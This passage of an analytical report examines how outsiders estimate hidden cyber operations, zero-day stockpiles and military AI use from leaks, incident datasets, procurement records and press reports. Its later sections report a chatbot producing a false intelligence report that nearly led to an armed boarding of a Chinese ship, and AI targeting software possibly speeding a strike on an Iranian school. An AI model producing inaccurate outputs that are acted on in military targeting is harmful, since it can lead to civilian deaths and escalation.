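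Until then the public had known of little beyond Stuxnet, which was exposed in 2010. The Hindu, an Indian newspaper, concluded from the new figures that the exposure had not deterred President Obama. But the count gives little idea of what the operations did, which could have ranged from altering a single file to disabling a whole network.

The next large American leak contained the tools themselves. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) that almost certainly came from the NSA. Healey (2016), in *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, counted 15 of them. Several used zero-days in security products from Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet. The NSA had known for three years that someone had its tools. It watched for signs that foreign spies were using them, saw none, and did not warn Cisco. Whoever took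 the files therefore knew more about the American arsenal in 2013 than the public did until 2016. In 2017 the group released a Windows exploit that other hackers soon built into the destructive WannaCry and NotPetya attacks.

Leaks from China have mostly shown how its hacking is organised. In February 2024 somebody posted files from I-Soon, a hacking contractor. The Day's *Leaked files from Chinese firm show vast international hacking effort* (2024) reports that I-Soon's customers included the police, the Ministry of State Security and the military, and that it had helped to target even friendly countries such as Pakistan and Cambodia. Dakota Cary of the security company SentinelOne told Fortune (2024) that the leak was "not a Snowden moment", but that other governments could now cite public data when they accused China of hacking.

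Documents from another Chinese company, CyberPeace, are closer to war planning. They describe Expedition Cloud, a platform on which teams practise attacks on copies of real foreign networks. The Record's *Leaked technical documents show China rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbors’ critical infrastructure* reports that the copies covered power, energy transmission and transport, and that the files named China's main opponents "in the South China Sea and Indochina directions". One team maps the network and a second attacks it, while the platform records every step for later study. The files assign no role to defenders and do not identify the government customer, the missions or the hacking tools. *Downrange*, an earlier study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had warned from public sources that Chinese teams sometimes practised on copies of their targets' networks. The leak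 confirmed this and revealed the type and region of the targets.

Two Russian leaks describe personnel and tools but do not establish what part they played in attacks. *Leaked Russian Cyber-Operations Training Materials* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an analysis of Bauman university records that trace a regular route from its classrooms to military cyber units. One 2024 graduate reportedly joined the unit known as Sandworm, which researchers have linked to NotPetya, but his posting does not prove that he took part in any attack. The other leak came from SpetsVuzAvtomatika, a research institute in Rostov-on-Don. Cybernews' *Massive leak links Russian research institute to Kremlin cyber warfare project* describes seven projects, from scanning for targets to stealing passwords, and direct work for Russian military units. The researchers who studied the files cautioned that the documents do not show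 whether anyone used all the tools.

A captured tool is better evidence of capability, but it may be unclear who owned it. In March 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) described a kit of 23 iPhone exploits that three groups had used during 2025: a customer of a surveillance company, a suspected Russian espionage group and criminals operating from China. Google did not name the maker. Two former employees of the American defence contractor L3Harris told TechCrunch that its Trenchant division had built at least part of the kit, according to another post by Schneier, *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026). Nextgov/FCW's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) treated an American origin as only a possibility.

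American exploits had certainly leaked by then. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* says that Peter Williams sold a Russian broker at least eight exploit components meant only for the United States and selected allies. A later release, *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, reports his sentence. An analyst who tallied the tools seen with each group would have counted Coruna three times and might still have missed the country that made it.

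Leaks probably over-represent contractors and careless organisations. The Expedition Cloud files came from a developer's malware-infected home computer, and I-Soon was a private contractor. A military unit that keeps its work on isolated machines is less likely to lose files in these ways. Leaks also tend to reveal a programme's purpose and structure sooner than how well its tools work.

### How attacks enter the datasets

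To count operations over many years, researchers compile incident datasets from public reports. The Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset covers attacks between pairs of rival states, and its second version lists a little over 400 incidents from 2000 to 2020. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC) has thousands of entries and a broader scope, which includes attacks by non-state groups if the attacker, target or public reaction is political. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, tracks publicly known operations since 2005 that appear to have had a state sponsor, and lists several hundred.

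An operation appears in one of these lists only if someone notices the intrusion, investigates it, decides who was responsible and publishes the result. The dataset's staff must then find the report and judge that it meets their rules. A completely successful secret operation is never noticed, so it is not listed.

Detecting an intrusion can take years. In early 2026 Cisco disclosed a flaw in its network management software that a sophisticated group had been exploiting since 2023, according to The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2026). A dataset that ended in 2025 would have omitted it. Because of such delays, recent years usually look quieter in the data than they were. The same article describes a suspected Chinese campaign that breached at least 53 organisations in 42 countries. One dataset might reasonably record that as one campaign, another as 42 attacks on states, and a third as 53 break-ins.

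Security companies supply much of the evidence for these estimates, and they have reasons to publish some cases and ignore others. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) collected 700 public reports from 2009 to 2018, 629 from companies and 71 from independent research centres. According to iGuRu (2020), only 82 of the company reports (13%) discussed attacks on civil society, such as activists and journalists, and only 22 (about 3.5%) were mainly about such attacks. The paper compared these reports with data from a helpline for activists and concluded that companies neglect victims who cannot buy their products, which leaves a "truncated sample" of cyber conflict.

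The study measured attacks on civil society, so it cannot provide a correction for attacks on armed forces. The same mechanism probably matters for those attacks too. A company that finds an intruder in a missile unit's network probably has a contract that forbids it to publish, and a military that finds one itself has no commercial reason to tell anybody.

The companies' nationality also matters because most of the widely read ones are Western. In *The rise of responsible behavior*, Yoffe, Matania and Sommer found that these companies balance their commercial interests against national security when they report on Western hackers. The datasets therefore probably contain too many Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean operations relative to American, British and Israeli ones. They also over-represent easily detected attacks on wealthy customers.

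Naming the attacker is also becoming less reliable. The hackers behind one recent espionage campaign accidentally left records on an open server showing that they had breached at least 284 mailboxes between September 2024 and March 2026, including at least 67 belonging to the Romanian air force. The researchers who found the server therefore had far better evidence than usual. Reporter.gr's *Εκτεταμένη κυβερνοεπίθεση*, a Greek summary of a Reuters investigation, says that they blamed a Russian military unit. Two outside specialists agreed about the link to Moscow, but one could not confirm the unit and the other disputed it.

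Analysts have often treated technical skill as a sign of a government's involvement. Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, reports that AI has removed much of the gap in skill between states and small actors. One of the operations in Anthropic's report was an exploit workshop run by Chinese undergraduates. If analysts keep attributing skilled attacks to states, incident datasets could show a rise in state activity that has not happened.

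### From recorded operations to real ones

If a dataset holds n operations and the detection rate is d, the estimated true number is n/d. For a dataset of 100 operations, the estimate is 200 if half of all operations become public and 1,000 if only 10% do. Nobody knows the detection rate, so the same recorded count is compatible with either estimate.

The Snowden budget, which lists 231 operations by the United States alone in 2011, allows a rare check on public incident counts. An early version of the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset listed about 110 incidents between all the rival states it covered from 2001 to 2011, or roughly ten a year. Even if the United States had carried out all ten, the dataset would have captured only about 4% of the American total for 2011. The comparison is rough, because the American agencies may have counted small actions that the dataset's rules would exclude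 or merge into one incident. It still suggests that a capture rate of 10% could be too optimistic for a skilled and secretive state.

Different detection rates can also make a dataset rank countries' activity in the wrong order. Suppose a dataset lists 80 operations by state A and 20 by state B. If half of A's operations become public but only 5% of B's do, the real totals are 160 for A and 400 for B, and policy-makers who relied on the dataset would wrongly conclude that A was more active.

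Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations by comparing two samples, and analysts could try the same with two datasets of cyber operations. If one lists 100 operations, the other lists 80, and 40 appear in both, then the first contains half of the second's entries. If it contains the same share of all operations, the total is 200. This method requires the datasets to be compiled independently, but in practice both draw on many of the same company reports, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate also misses operations that nobody has published, because they cannot appear in either dataset.

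The most important finding for strategic stability may be that a dataset records no break-ins to nuclear command and control. If there had been n break-ins, each with a chance d of becoming public, the probability of recording none would be (1 − d)ⁿ. With five break-ins and d at 50%, that probability is about 3%, so an empty record would be reassuring. With d at 10%, it is 59%, so the record would more likely than not be empty even after five successful break-ins.

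### Estimating the American stock of zero-days

Other researchers have tried to estimate how many zero-days a government holds. Most of the public evidence concerns the United States, where agencies use an official procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw or keep it for their own use. Its charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favours disclosure unless there is a demonstrable overriding interest in using the flaw.

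In 2016 Healey, of Columbia University, and his students estimated that the US government had dozens of zero-days, while many experts thought it had hundreds or thousands. They began with another figure from the Snowden files, the NSA's budget of $25.1 million for buying software flaws, which would buy between 50 and 250 a year at the prices they considered. They assumed that the NSA found about as many itself and that the FBI and CIA together bought about as many as the NSA did, which implies a total of 150 to 750 a year. The NSA had said that it disclosed 91% of the flaws it reviewed in products made or used in the United States. If the government kept the other 9%, it would retain between 14 and 68 a year.

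That estimate covered the period before January 2014, when President Obama moved the decisions to the White House. For later years, Healey relied on press reports that the government had kept only about two of the roughly 100 flaws it reviewed in one year, probably 2015. He was highly confident that the government now kept fewer than ten a year.

Healey estimated the total stock from yearly additions and the rate at which zero-days stop being useful. He assumed that agencies use up about half each year, that manufacturers or other hackers find a quarter, and that an unused flaw has a half-life of about 12 months. With these assumptions, he found it difficult to reach a stock much above 50 or 60. His estimate excluded flaws in military equipment and in products that neither the United States nor its allies use, which are the flaws most likely to matter in a war with Russia or China.

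Healey then checked his estimate against the Shadow Brokers release. He reasoned that if its two confirmed new zero-days were 2% of the NSA's stock, the whole stock would be 100, near the top of his range. But the 2% was an assumption, and at 0.2% the same calculation would give 1,000.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report from the American research institute RAND, gave the first detailed data on how long zero-days last. It covered exploits that a private research group had developed between 2002 and 2016. The collection contained 207 exploits, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*. They lasted an average of 6.9 years after discovery, though a quarter lasted less than about 18 months. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the underlying flaws.

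This changes the stock estimate considerably. If additions and losses are steady, the stock equals the number added each year multiplied by their average life in years. A half-life of 12 months corresponds to an average life of 1.44 years.

| Zero-days kept each year | Stock if they last 1.44 years (Healey's half-life) | Stock if they last 6.9 years (Ablon and Bogart) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 7 | About 35 |
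| 30 | About 43 | About 207 |

The RAND figure may not apply to a government. Spies who use an exploit risk exposing it, and the private group's stock may have contained unusually durable flaws. Ablon and Bogart also found that exploits bought from others lasted only 1.4 years on average, almost exactly what Healey's half-life implies. An agency that buys most of its zero-days could therefore hold only about a fifth as many as an agency that finds its own at the same rate. Outsiders do not know what share of their zero-days agencies currently buy.

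Researchers also disagree about how often two people find the same flaw. In *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, Herr, Ablon and colleagues estimate a rate of 10 to 15%, based on reports about the Chrome and Firefox browsers, Android phones and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. In their sample of 2,649 flaws, 268 had duplicate reports. People who report flaws to manufacturers often search the same popular products with similar methods, so they probably duplicate each other's discoveries more often than those of a secretive government team.

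The first official annual count did little to narrow the range. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, says that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023. Ten of these came from reviews that had begun in earlier years, which implies that agencies had held at least ten flaws before disclosing them. The appendix does not say how many flaws they kept, which would be about four if they still disclosed 91% of those they reviewed, or 39 if they disclosed half.

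Congress can learn more than the public because, according to Zetter's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, the classified version of the report must tell the intelligence committees how many flaws were submitted for review and how many agencies excluded from it. Exclusions can matter a great deal. In 2016, for example, the FBI paid for a tool to unlock an iPhone without buying the details of the flaw it used, and then said it knew too little to submit the flaw for review.

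Even a correct estimate of a zero-day stockpile would be an incomplete measure of cyber power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* notes that mature cyber forces still mainly use known flaws, which they can exploit in any system that has not been patched. A zero-day is also only one component of a weapon. Coruna needed 23 exploits to attack iPhones running software from 2019 to 2023, because Apple's updates kept fixing the flaws that older exploits relied on.

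Budgets offer another way to estimate how many working weapons a programme has. In *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, Tierney, Wilson and colleagues calculated that the Marines would have to spend between $125 million and $375 million over five years to keep at least five weapons working. That is $5 million to $15 million per weapon each year. An analyst who learned that a similar programme had a budget of $150 million a year could infer that it maintained between 10 and 30 weapons, but only if its costs resembled the Marines'.

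### What AI-found flaws do to these estimates

The old figures come from a period when finding flaws required scarce human experts. *Crash exploit and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) found that zero-days were becoming harder to exploit, more expensive and more opaque, while China was directing much of East Asia's supply to its own military and intelligence services. AI systems then began finding flaws in large numbers. Anthropic said that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws. VulnCheck, a security company, noted that the original announcement named only one, and that a later dashboard reported 88 published advisories. Outsiders could therefore check only a small part of the total.

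More searching by defenders should shorten the life of a secret flaw. At the RAND rate of 5.7% a year, a government would lose about 16% of its stock to outside discovery in three years. If defenders with AI found half of the remaining flaws each year, the government would lose 88% over the same period. Governments can also use AI to find replacements and to write exploits faster than the 22-day median in the RAND data. A state that added 50 zero-days a year and kept each for about eight months would have a stock of about 35, as would a state that added five a year and kept each for 6.9 years. After a mass patching, the first state could recover quickly, while the second would need years.

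The size of a state's stock of flaws may therefore become less important than how quickly it can find and use new ones, which depends on its models, computers and staff. A leaked inventory like the Shadow Brokers' files would give outsiders little evidence of that speed.

Weapons may get security fixes later than ordinary software. Tierney and colleagues found that phones received minor updates about every 20 days and industrial control systems about every 178 days, and GAO auditors found that weapon programmes could need months to test a patch. AI may therefore clear flaws from office computers long before it clears them from military equipment. Meanwhile, attackers can study a published patch to learn where to look in systems that have not installed it. A state that expects its exploit to expire soon also has a reason to use it early, which could make a crisis more dangerous even if no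 state's stock of exploits has grown.

### North Korea's missile failures

Whether secret attacks can be inferred from their effects became a public dispute in March 2017. The New York Times reported that President Obama had ordered the Pentagon three years earlier to step up cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missiles, in the hope of sabotaging launches. The newspaper pointed to the many failures that followed. The Musudan, a missile designed to reach the American base on Guam, had the worst record, with only one clearly successful flight in eight launches in 2016.

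Missile specialists, including Jeffrey Lewis and John Schilling, doubted that sabotage was needed to explain the failures. The Musudan was a new missile with a difficult engine, and North Korea launched it repeatedly with little time to diagnose each failure. North Korea's older Scud and Nodong missiles mostly worked during the same period. The Times reporters had acknowledged that bad manufacturing and incompetence could also destroy missiles.

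Without knowing how often the Musudan would have failed anyway, analysts could not tell from the number of failures whether it had been sabotaged. Suppose, using invented rates, that a sabotaged launch would fail 85% of the time. The chance of exactly seven failures in eight launches would then be 38%. The table compares this with the chance of the same result without sabotage, and shows how likely an analyst who began with even odds should then consider sabotage.

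| Failure rate without sabotage | Chance of seven failures in eight | Probability of sabotage afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.008% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 3% | 92% |
| 70% | 20% | 66% |
| 85% | 38% | 50% |

Someone who thought the Musudan was a copy of a proven Soviet design would start near the top of the table and feel almost certain of sabotage, while someone who thought it was a rushed prototype would start near the bottom and learn almost nothing. An analyst would normally estimate the missile's normal failure rate from launches before the campaign, but North Korea had not flown the Musudan before 2016. The calculation also treats the launches as independent. If one uncorrected design fault caused most of the failures, seven failures are hardly more informative than one.

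Three North Korean launch attempts failed in April 2017, but in May the Hwasong-12, a missile with a different engine, flew successfully. Successful tests of intercontinental missiles followed in July and November, so any sabotage did not stop the programme. These launches do not show whether sabotage had occurred, because changing the engine could have removed either a design fault or a part that American agents had tampered with.

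Better evidence probably existed in secret. American records would show which launches, if any, the Pentagon had attacked, and North Korean flight data might show how each missile failed. But neither government had much reason to publish this evidence. The United States would have exposed its method or admitted that it had none, and North Korea would have revealed its weaknesses. The North Koreans may not have known whether sabotage caused the failures, because a sabotaged part can fail in the same way as a badly made one.

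## Open sources and press reports on military AI

Analysts of military AI have more evidence than those who tried to explain North Korea's missile failures, who had little to study except the failures themselves. Armed forces buy much of their AI from private companies, and these purchases leave public records. Researchers also read patents and scientific papers, examine satellite images and watch battlefield footage. When something goes wrong, they often depend on journalists' interviews with anonymous officials.

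### What each kind of source can show

Patents and research papers give early evidence of what scientists are trying to build. Patent applications normally become public about 18 months after filing, but China and the United States can both keep patents secret on national security grounds. A patented device may also never work. Papers sometimes include test results, but researchers may stop publishing once their work becomes important. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and inferred that they were working on a bomb. A similar gap in AI papers would be harder to interpret, because AI researchers also stop publishing when they join companies that guard their methods.

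Contracts with companies show what a military has access to. The American armed forces plan strikes with the Maven Smart System, software that Palantir built under a $1.3 billion contract, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). In May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals that let companies including Nvidia, Google and SpaceX put AI systems on its classified networks, as Setty (2026) reported in *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use*. Once a system is on those networks, outsiders cannot see who uses it or for what.

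Satellite images of a data centre can give a rough idea of its computing power, because the cooling equipment on the roof indicates how much electricity the building uses. If it uses 100 megawatts and each AI chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the building could run about 70,000 chips. The images do not show who uses the chips, and the users may include military researchers renting capacity from a commercial owner. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research in China, bought two of Nvidia's H200 chips in October 2026. It also rented computing capacity from Chinese companies under five contracts, according to Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*.

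Battlefield footage can prove that a weapon exists and has hit something. But the side that fired it usually chooses what to publish, so the videos mostly show hits and cannot give a failure rate. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting picks out fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. A viewer who had seen only published strikes would probably guess a much higher figure.

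### Chinese military purchasing

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are secretive but have published some of their purchasing plans for two decades. When the PLA opened a procurement website in 2005, a Chinese officer said it would reduce corruption (Lewis 2005, *PLA Procurement Website*). Public notices also help the PLA find commercial suppliers it has not used before.

Researchers at Georgetown University's CSET have published the most detailed studies of these documents. *Harnessed Lightning* examined AI contracts from 2020. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) studied who won later contracts, and *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) studied what the PLA had asked for.

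| Study | Documents | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 343 AI equipment contracts, from more than 66,000 records | 2020 | AI was about 1.9% of public contracts |
| McFaul and colleagues | 2,857 notices of AI-related awards | 2023–2024 | 1,560 organisations won at least one |
| Probasco and colleagues | More than 9,000 AI-related requests | 2023–2024 | Requests for every domain of warfare |

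The requests are surprisingly specific. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and another was for software to make deepfakes from material in at least ten languages. Several were for software to predict political events from news and social media. Probasco and colleagues also found many requests for help detecting submarines, such as software to recognise them from sonar data. The requests about submarines matter most for strategic stability, because much of America's second-strike capability is on submarines.

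The documents do not show whether any of this worked. Most of the requests had small budgets, and many set deadlines of three to six months, so the PLA was probably experimenting. The researchers found no requests for major weapon systems. Requests about targeting in space were shorter and less detailed than the rest, which suggests that the public record contains less detail on more sensitive subjects.

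The dataset contains no classified tenders, and McFaul and colleagues write that it "almost certainly underestimates" the full scale of purchasing. A company that does well on a public contract may also be invited to bid for non-public ones. If so, the public notices would include a supplier's early, small jobs but not the larger ones that followed. But the researchers also defined AI broadly. The requests include face-recognition cameras for the gates of military bases, and the researchers included doubtful cases involving space and cyber operations. The total of 9,000 is therefore a poor guide to how much AI the PLA intends to use in combat.

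Published contract prices may cover only a small part of the PLA's spending on AI. Of the 2,857 award notices, 2,090 gave a price, and these added up to $535.5 million over two years, an average of about $256,000 each. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* cites a consultancy's estimate of $158 billion for all PLA procurement in 2024. If AI still made up 1.9% of purchases, and if that share applied to money as well as to the number of contracts, the PLA would be spending about $3 billion a year on AI, and the published prices would cover roughly a tenth of that. Both assumptions are weak, and the article still quotes CSET's older estimate of more than $1.6 billion a year.

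The number of award notices rose from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of about 20% (the study gives 16%). This could mean that purchasing increased or that a larger share of purchases was published, which would be a serious problem for anyone trying to detect a sudden build-up from these notices.

### Sources that have narrowed

In April 2023 CNKI, China's main database of academic papers, cut many foreign universities off from parts of its collection, including dissertations and conference papers. The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online, which is partly why they did not cite individual documents. Other analysts cannot check their reading without asking them for the sources.

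Some Chinese records are still available. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists purchases of restricted American hardware recorded in Chinese government documents from July 2025 to January 2026. Reuters found 26 relevant procurement and corporate records from 2026. According to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, a larger study by Costello (2026) for the data company WireScreen examined more than 3,800 tenders and found that PLA units and academies had asked for specific models of AI chip 540 times between 2019 and 2025. C4ADS and Reuters mostly describe universities and research institutes, so an analyst who relied on them would learn less about combat units than CSET did. If the number of public notices falls after 2024, greater secrecy would be at least as likely an explanation as lower spending.

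Satellite images have also become harder to get because the United States asked for a halt to their distribution. It was responding to Chinese companies that, during the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, used AI to analyse satellite images and other open data and published details of American military movements, according to OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Expose U.S. Military Movements During Iran Conflict* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one of the companies, MizarVision, claims to have exposed the refuelling patterns of American aircraft carrier groups. MizarVision does not disclose its data sources. A halt may protect American ships, but it also affects researchers who use the same images to check what a missile hit.

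In October 2025 most major news organisations gave up their Pentagon press passes rather than accept new rules that allowed officials to expel reporters for seeking information the department had not approved for release. Reporters still find sources inside the armed forces, but they have fewer chances to check one official's account against another's, and officials who talk to them take a greater risk.

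### Why autonomy is hard to see

The best-known claim that a weapon chose its own human targets concerns the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and crashes into its target. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts described fighting in Libya a year earlier, when forces loyal to the Tripoli government pushed back those of General Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's retreating troops. It added that the autonomous systems needed no data link to their operators and had a true "fire, forget and find" capability. Newspapers soon reported that a machine might have attacked people on its own for the first time.

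The panel did not report that a Kargu-2 had killed someone without an operator's decision. The "or" in its wording leaves open which weapons attacked the troops, and "remotely" could mean a person was steering. The sentence about data links describes what the weapons could do, not how anyone used them in a particular attack. The chief executive of STM, the manufacturer, said in June 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button, although STM had a commercial reason to say so after the bad publicity.

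Photographs and wreckage could not show whether a drone had chosen its own target, because the difference lies in the software. The same drone can follow an operator's commands, track a target that the operator has marked, or search for a target by itself, and its final dive looks the same in each case. Even a recording that showed no radio signal during the last few seconds would be ambiguous, since the operator might have picked the target beforehand. The drone's memory or the operator's tablet would provide better evidence, but outsiders rarely obtain either. Analysts who count autonomous weapons from manufacturers' brochures will probably overestimate how often armies use them autonomously, but they will find almost no cases if they count only confirmed attacks.

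### The Chinese ship

In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September 2026, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported that American forces had nearly acted on a false intelligence report that spring, during the war with Iran. The intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

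The Israeli news site Ynet gives the fullest summary of how the mistake happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. This second use may have mattered as much as the first, because commanders are used to trusting documents in that format. Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and called off the operation.

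This account rests on four anonymous sources, who may not be independent, since all could have learned of the incident from the same internal review. No public document, photograph or named witness supports it. Summaries of CNN's story also differ. Ynet attributes the preparations for boarding to all four sources, but BOL News' *AI-generated false report puts Chinese ship in U.S. crosshairs* attributes the detail about armed personnel to only two. Many other outlets repeated the story, but they relied on CNN and added no evidence.

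The Pentagon and the Hawaii-based command that supplied the information about the manifest did not answer CNN's questions. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately reply to a later request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The silence is evidence that the story is true, since a false one would have been easy to deny, but the evidence is weak because the Pentagon often declines to discuss intelligence.

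CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst used. The use of secret intercepts suggests that the chatbot ran on a government network, but does not identify the model. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* quotes a former senior official who described the government's internal tools as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". Several companies had agreements with the Pentagon by then or soon afterwards, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*. If the chatbot was based on a commercial model and outsiders knew which one, they could give that model similar manifests and measure how often it makes the same kind of mistake.

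One source told CNN that the false report "almost started a war", which is a judgement about how China would have responded. In 1993 American officials claimed that another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none, and the dispute ended without fighting. Human analysts can make this kind of mistake without AI, and a confrontation over it need not lead to war. But China had agreed to the 1993 inspection. An armed boarding during a nearby war would have given both governments less time to find the error.

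### The school in Minab

The evidence about the school in Minab, in southern Iran, is much better, because the strike left physical traces. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times. UN and Iranian officials have put the death toll at 168 or more.

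The school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, on land that had once belonged to the base. Commercial satellite images show that walls and new entrances separated the two by 2017. A 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings on the ground, and the school had its own website. Anyone who had checked recent public sources could have learned that children were there.

Information about what happened inside the American armed forces comes mainly from anonymous officials who took part in a Pentagon inquiry. They told Bloomberg that the inquiry had been almost complete for several months, but the Pentagon has not released its report. In their account, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The database kept listing the school as a military facility, and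 someone entered the school into Maven with other possible targets. Preparing a target list had once taken staff hours, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes. Some Central Command staff expected the software to warn them about outdated intelligence, though it is not clear why.

The officials also blamed staff cuts. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site before the strike.

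Officials have said little on the record about the Minab school strike. The Pentagon says the strike is still under investigation. President Trump said in July that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

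People who disagree about AI's role are partly answering different questions. Former military officials have said that humans were to blame because they had supplied old data. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Maven project, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Both views fit the anonymous officials' account of the inquiry, in which the false database entry was a human error. But the AI may have made a deadly strike more likely by speeding up the work and giving staff too much confidence in the data.

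Suppose that two of 1,000 proposed targets are schools or hospitals, and that careful reviewers would catch each error 80% of the time. On average, 0.4 of these sites would stay on the list. If faster software and misplaced trust cut the reviewers' success rate to 40%, the average would rise to 1.2. The software would have tripled the average number of mistaken strikes without creating any false information.

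The public does not know whether Maven's AI recommended the school as a target or only displayed it, or how long any person spent checking it. Military Times reports that Maven used Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets and draft legal justifications, but that does not show that Maven used Claude for this target. The Pentagon has the software's records and could probably answer these questions from them.

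### What one near miss implies

If CNN's account of the ship is right, we can estimate how many similar incidents have happened, including those kept secret, by assuming that each near miss has the same chance of becoming public. As with recorded cyber operations, the simplest estimate is the number reported, here one, divided by that chance. But a single case is very little evidence, so the true number could plausibly be much larger. The last column of this table gives the largest true number for which the chance of seeing no more than one report would still be at least 5%.

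| Chance that a near miss becomes public | Simplest estimate of the true number | Largest plausible number |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 7 |
| 10% | 10 | 45 |
| 1% | 100 | About 470 |

Nobody knows which row applies. The chance of disclosure also varies with the type of incident. An operation that put aircraft in the air over a Chinese ship involved many people and was dramatic enough that some of them told a reporter. An AI error that one officer caught at a desk would probably never reach the press. Hidden incidents as serious as this one may therefore be few, while minor ones may be very common. One of CNN's sources said the false output was not an isolated case, but was referring to AI errors in general, not to other aborted boardings. After the Minab strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that checks for problems in the intelligence behind each target. A person familiar with the work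 told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies, which suggests the data contained other mistakes.

CNN reported the incident about five months or more after it happened, so reports of other incidents from the same war could still appear. Near misses in the Chinese or Russian armed forces are much less likely to become public, so press reports, like published audits, make the American armed forces look worse by comparison.

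A large number of hidden near misses would be partly reassuring, because in each one someone caught the error in time. If officials had stopped ten mistaken boardings of Chinese ships and allowed none, the chance that the next error would get through would probably be below 26%. If they had stopped 45, it would probably be below 7%. Outsiders could be fairly confident that no mistaken boarding had gone ahead, because China would know if American troops had boarded one of its ships and could protest. But this reasoning assumes that the checks remain as careful as before, and in Minab one mistake got through when planners were in a hurry.

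### AI in nuclear command and control

Much less information is available about nuclear forces. The researchers Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told the defence website War on the Rocks in 2026 that AI in US nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. They mentioned continuing work in one area, the cybersecurity of nuclear command networks. Their account fits the Federation of American Scientists' finding that American early warning relies mostly on older, rule-based methods. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would help commanders to make decisions but must not make the decisions for them. Readers cannot learn from these statements which programs the command uses or how often those programs make mistakes.

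The public evidence on Russia is older and scarcer. Perimeter dates from the 1980s, and outsiders do not know whether engineers have since added machine learning to it. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that President Vladimir Putin announced in 2018, would have to steer itself for thousands of miles. As with the Kargu-2, the ability to navigate alone does not show how much the software is allowed to decide. It also does not show how Russian leaders would order a launch.

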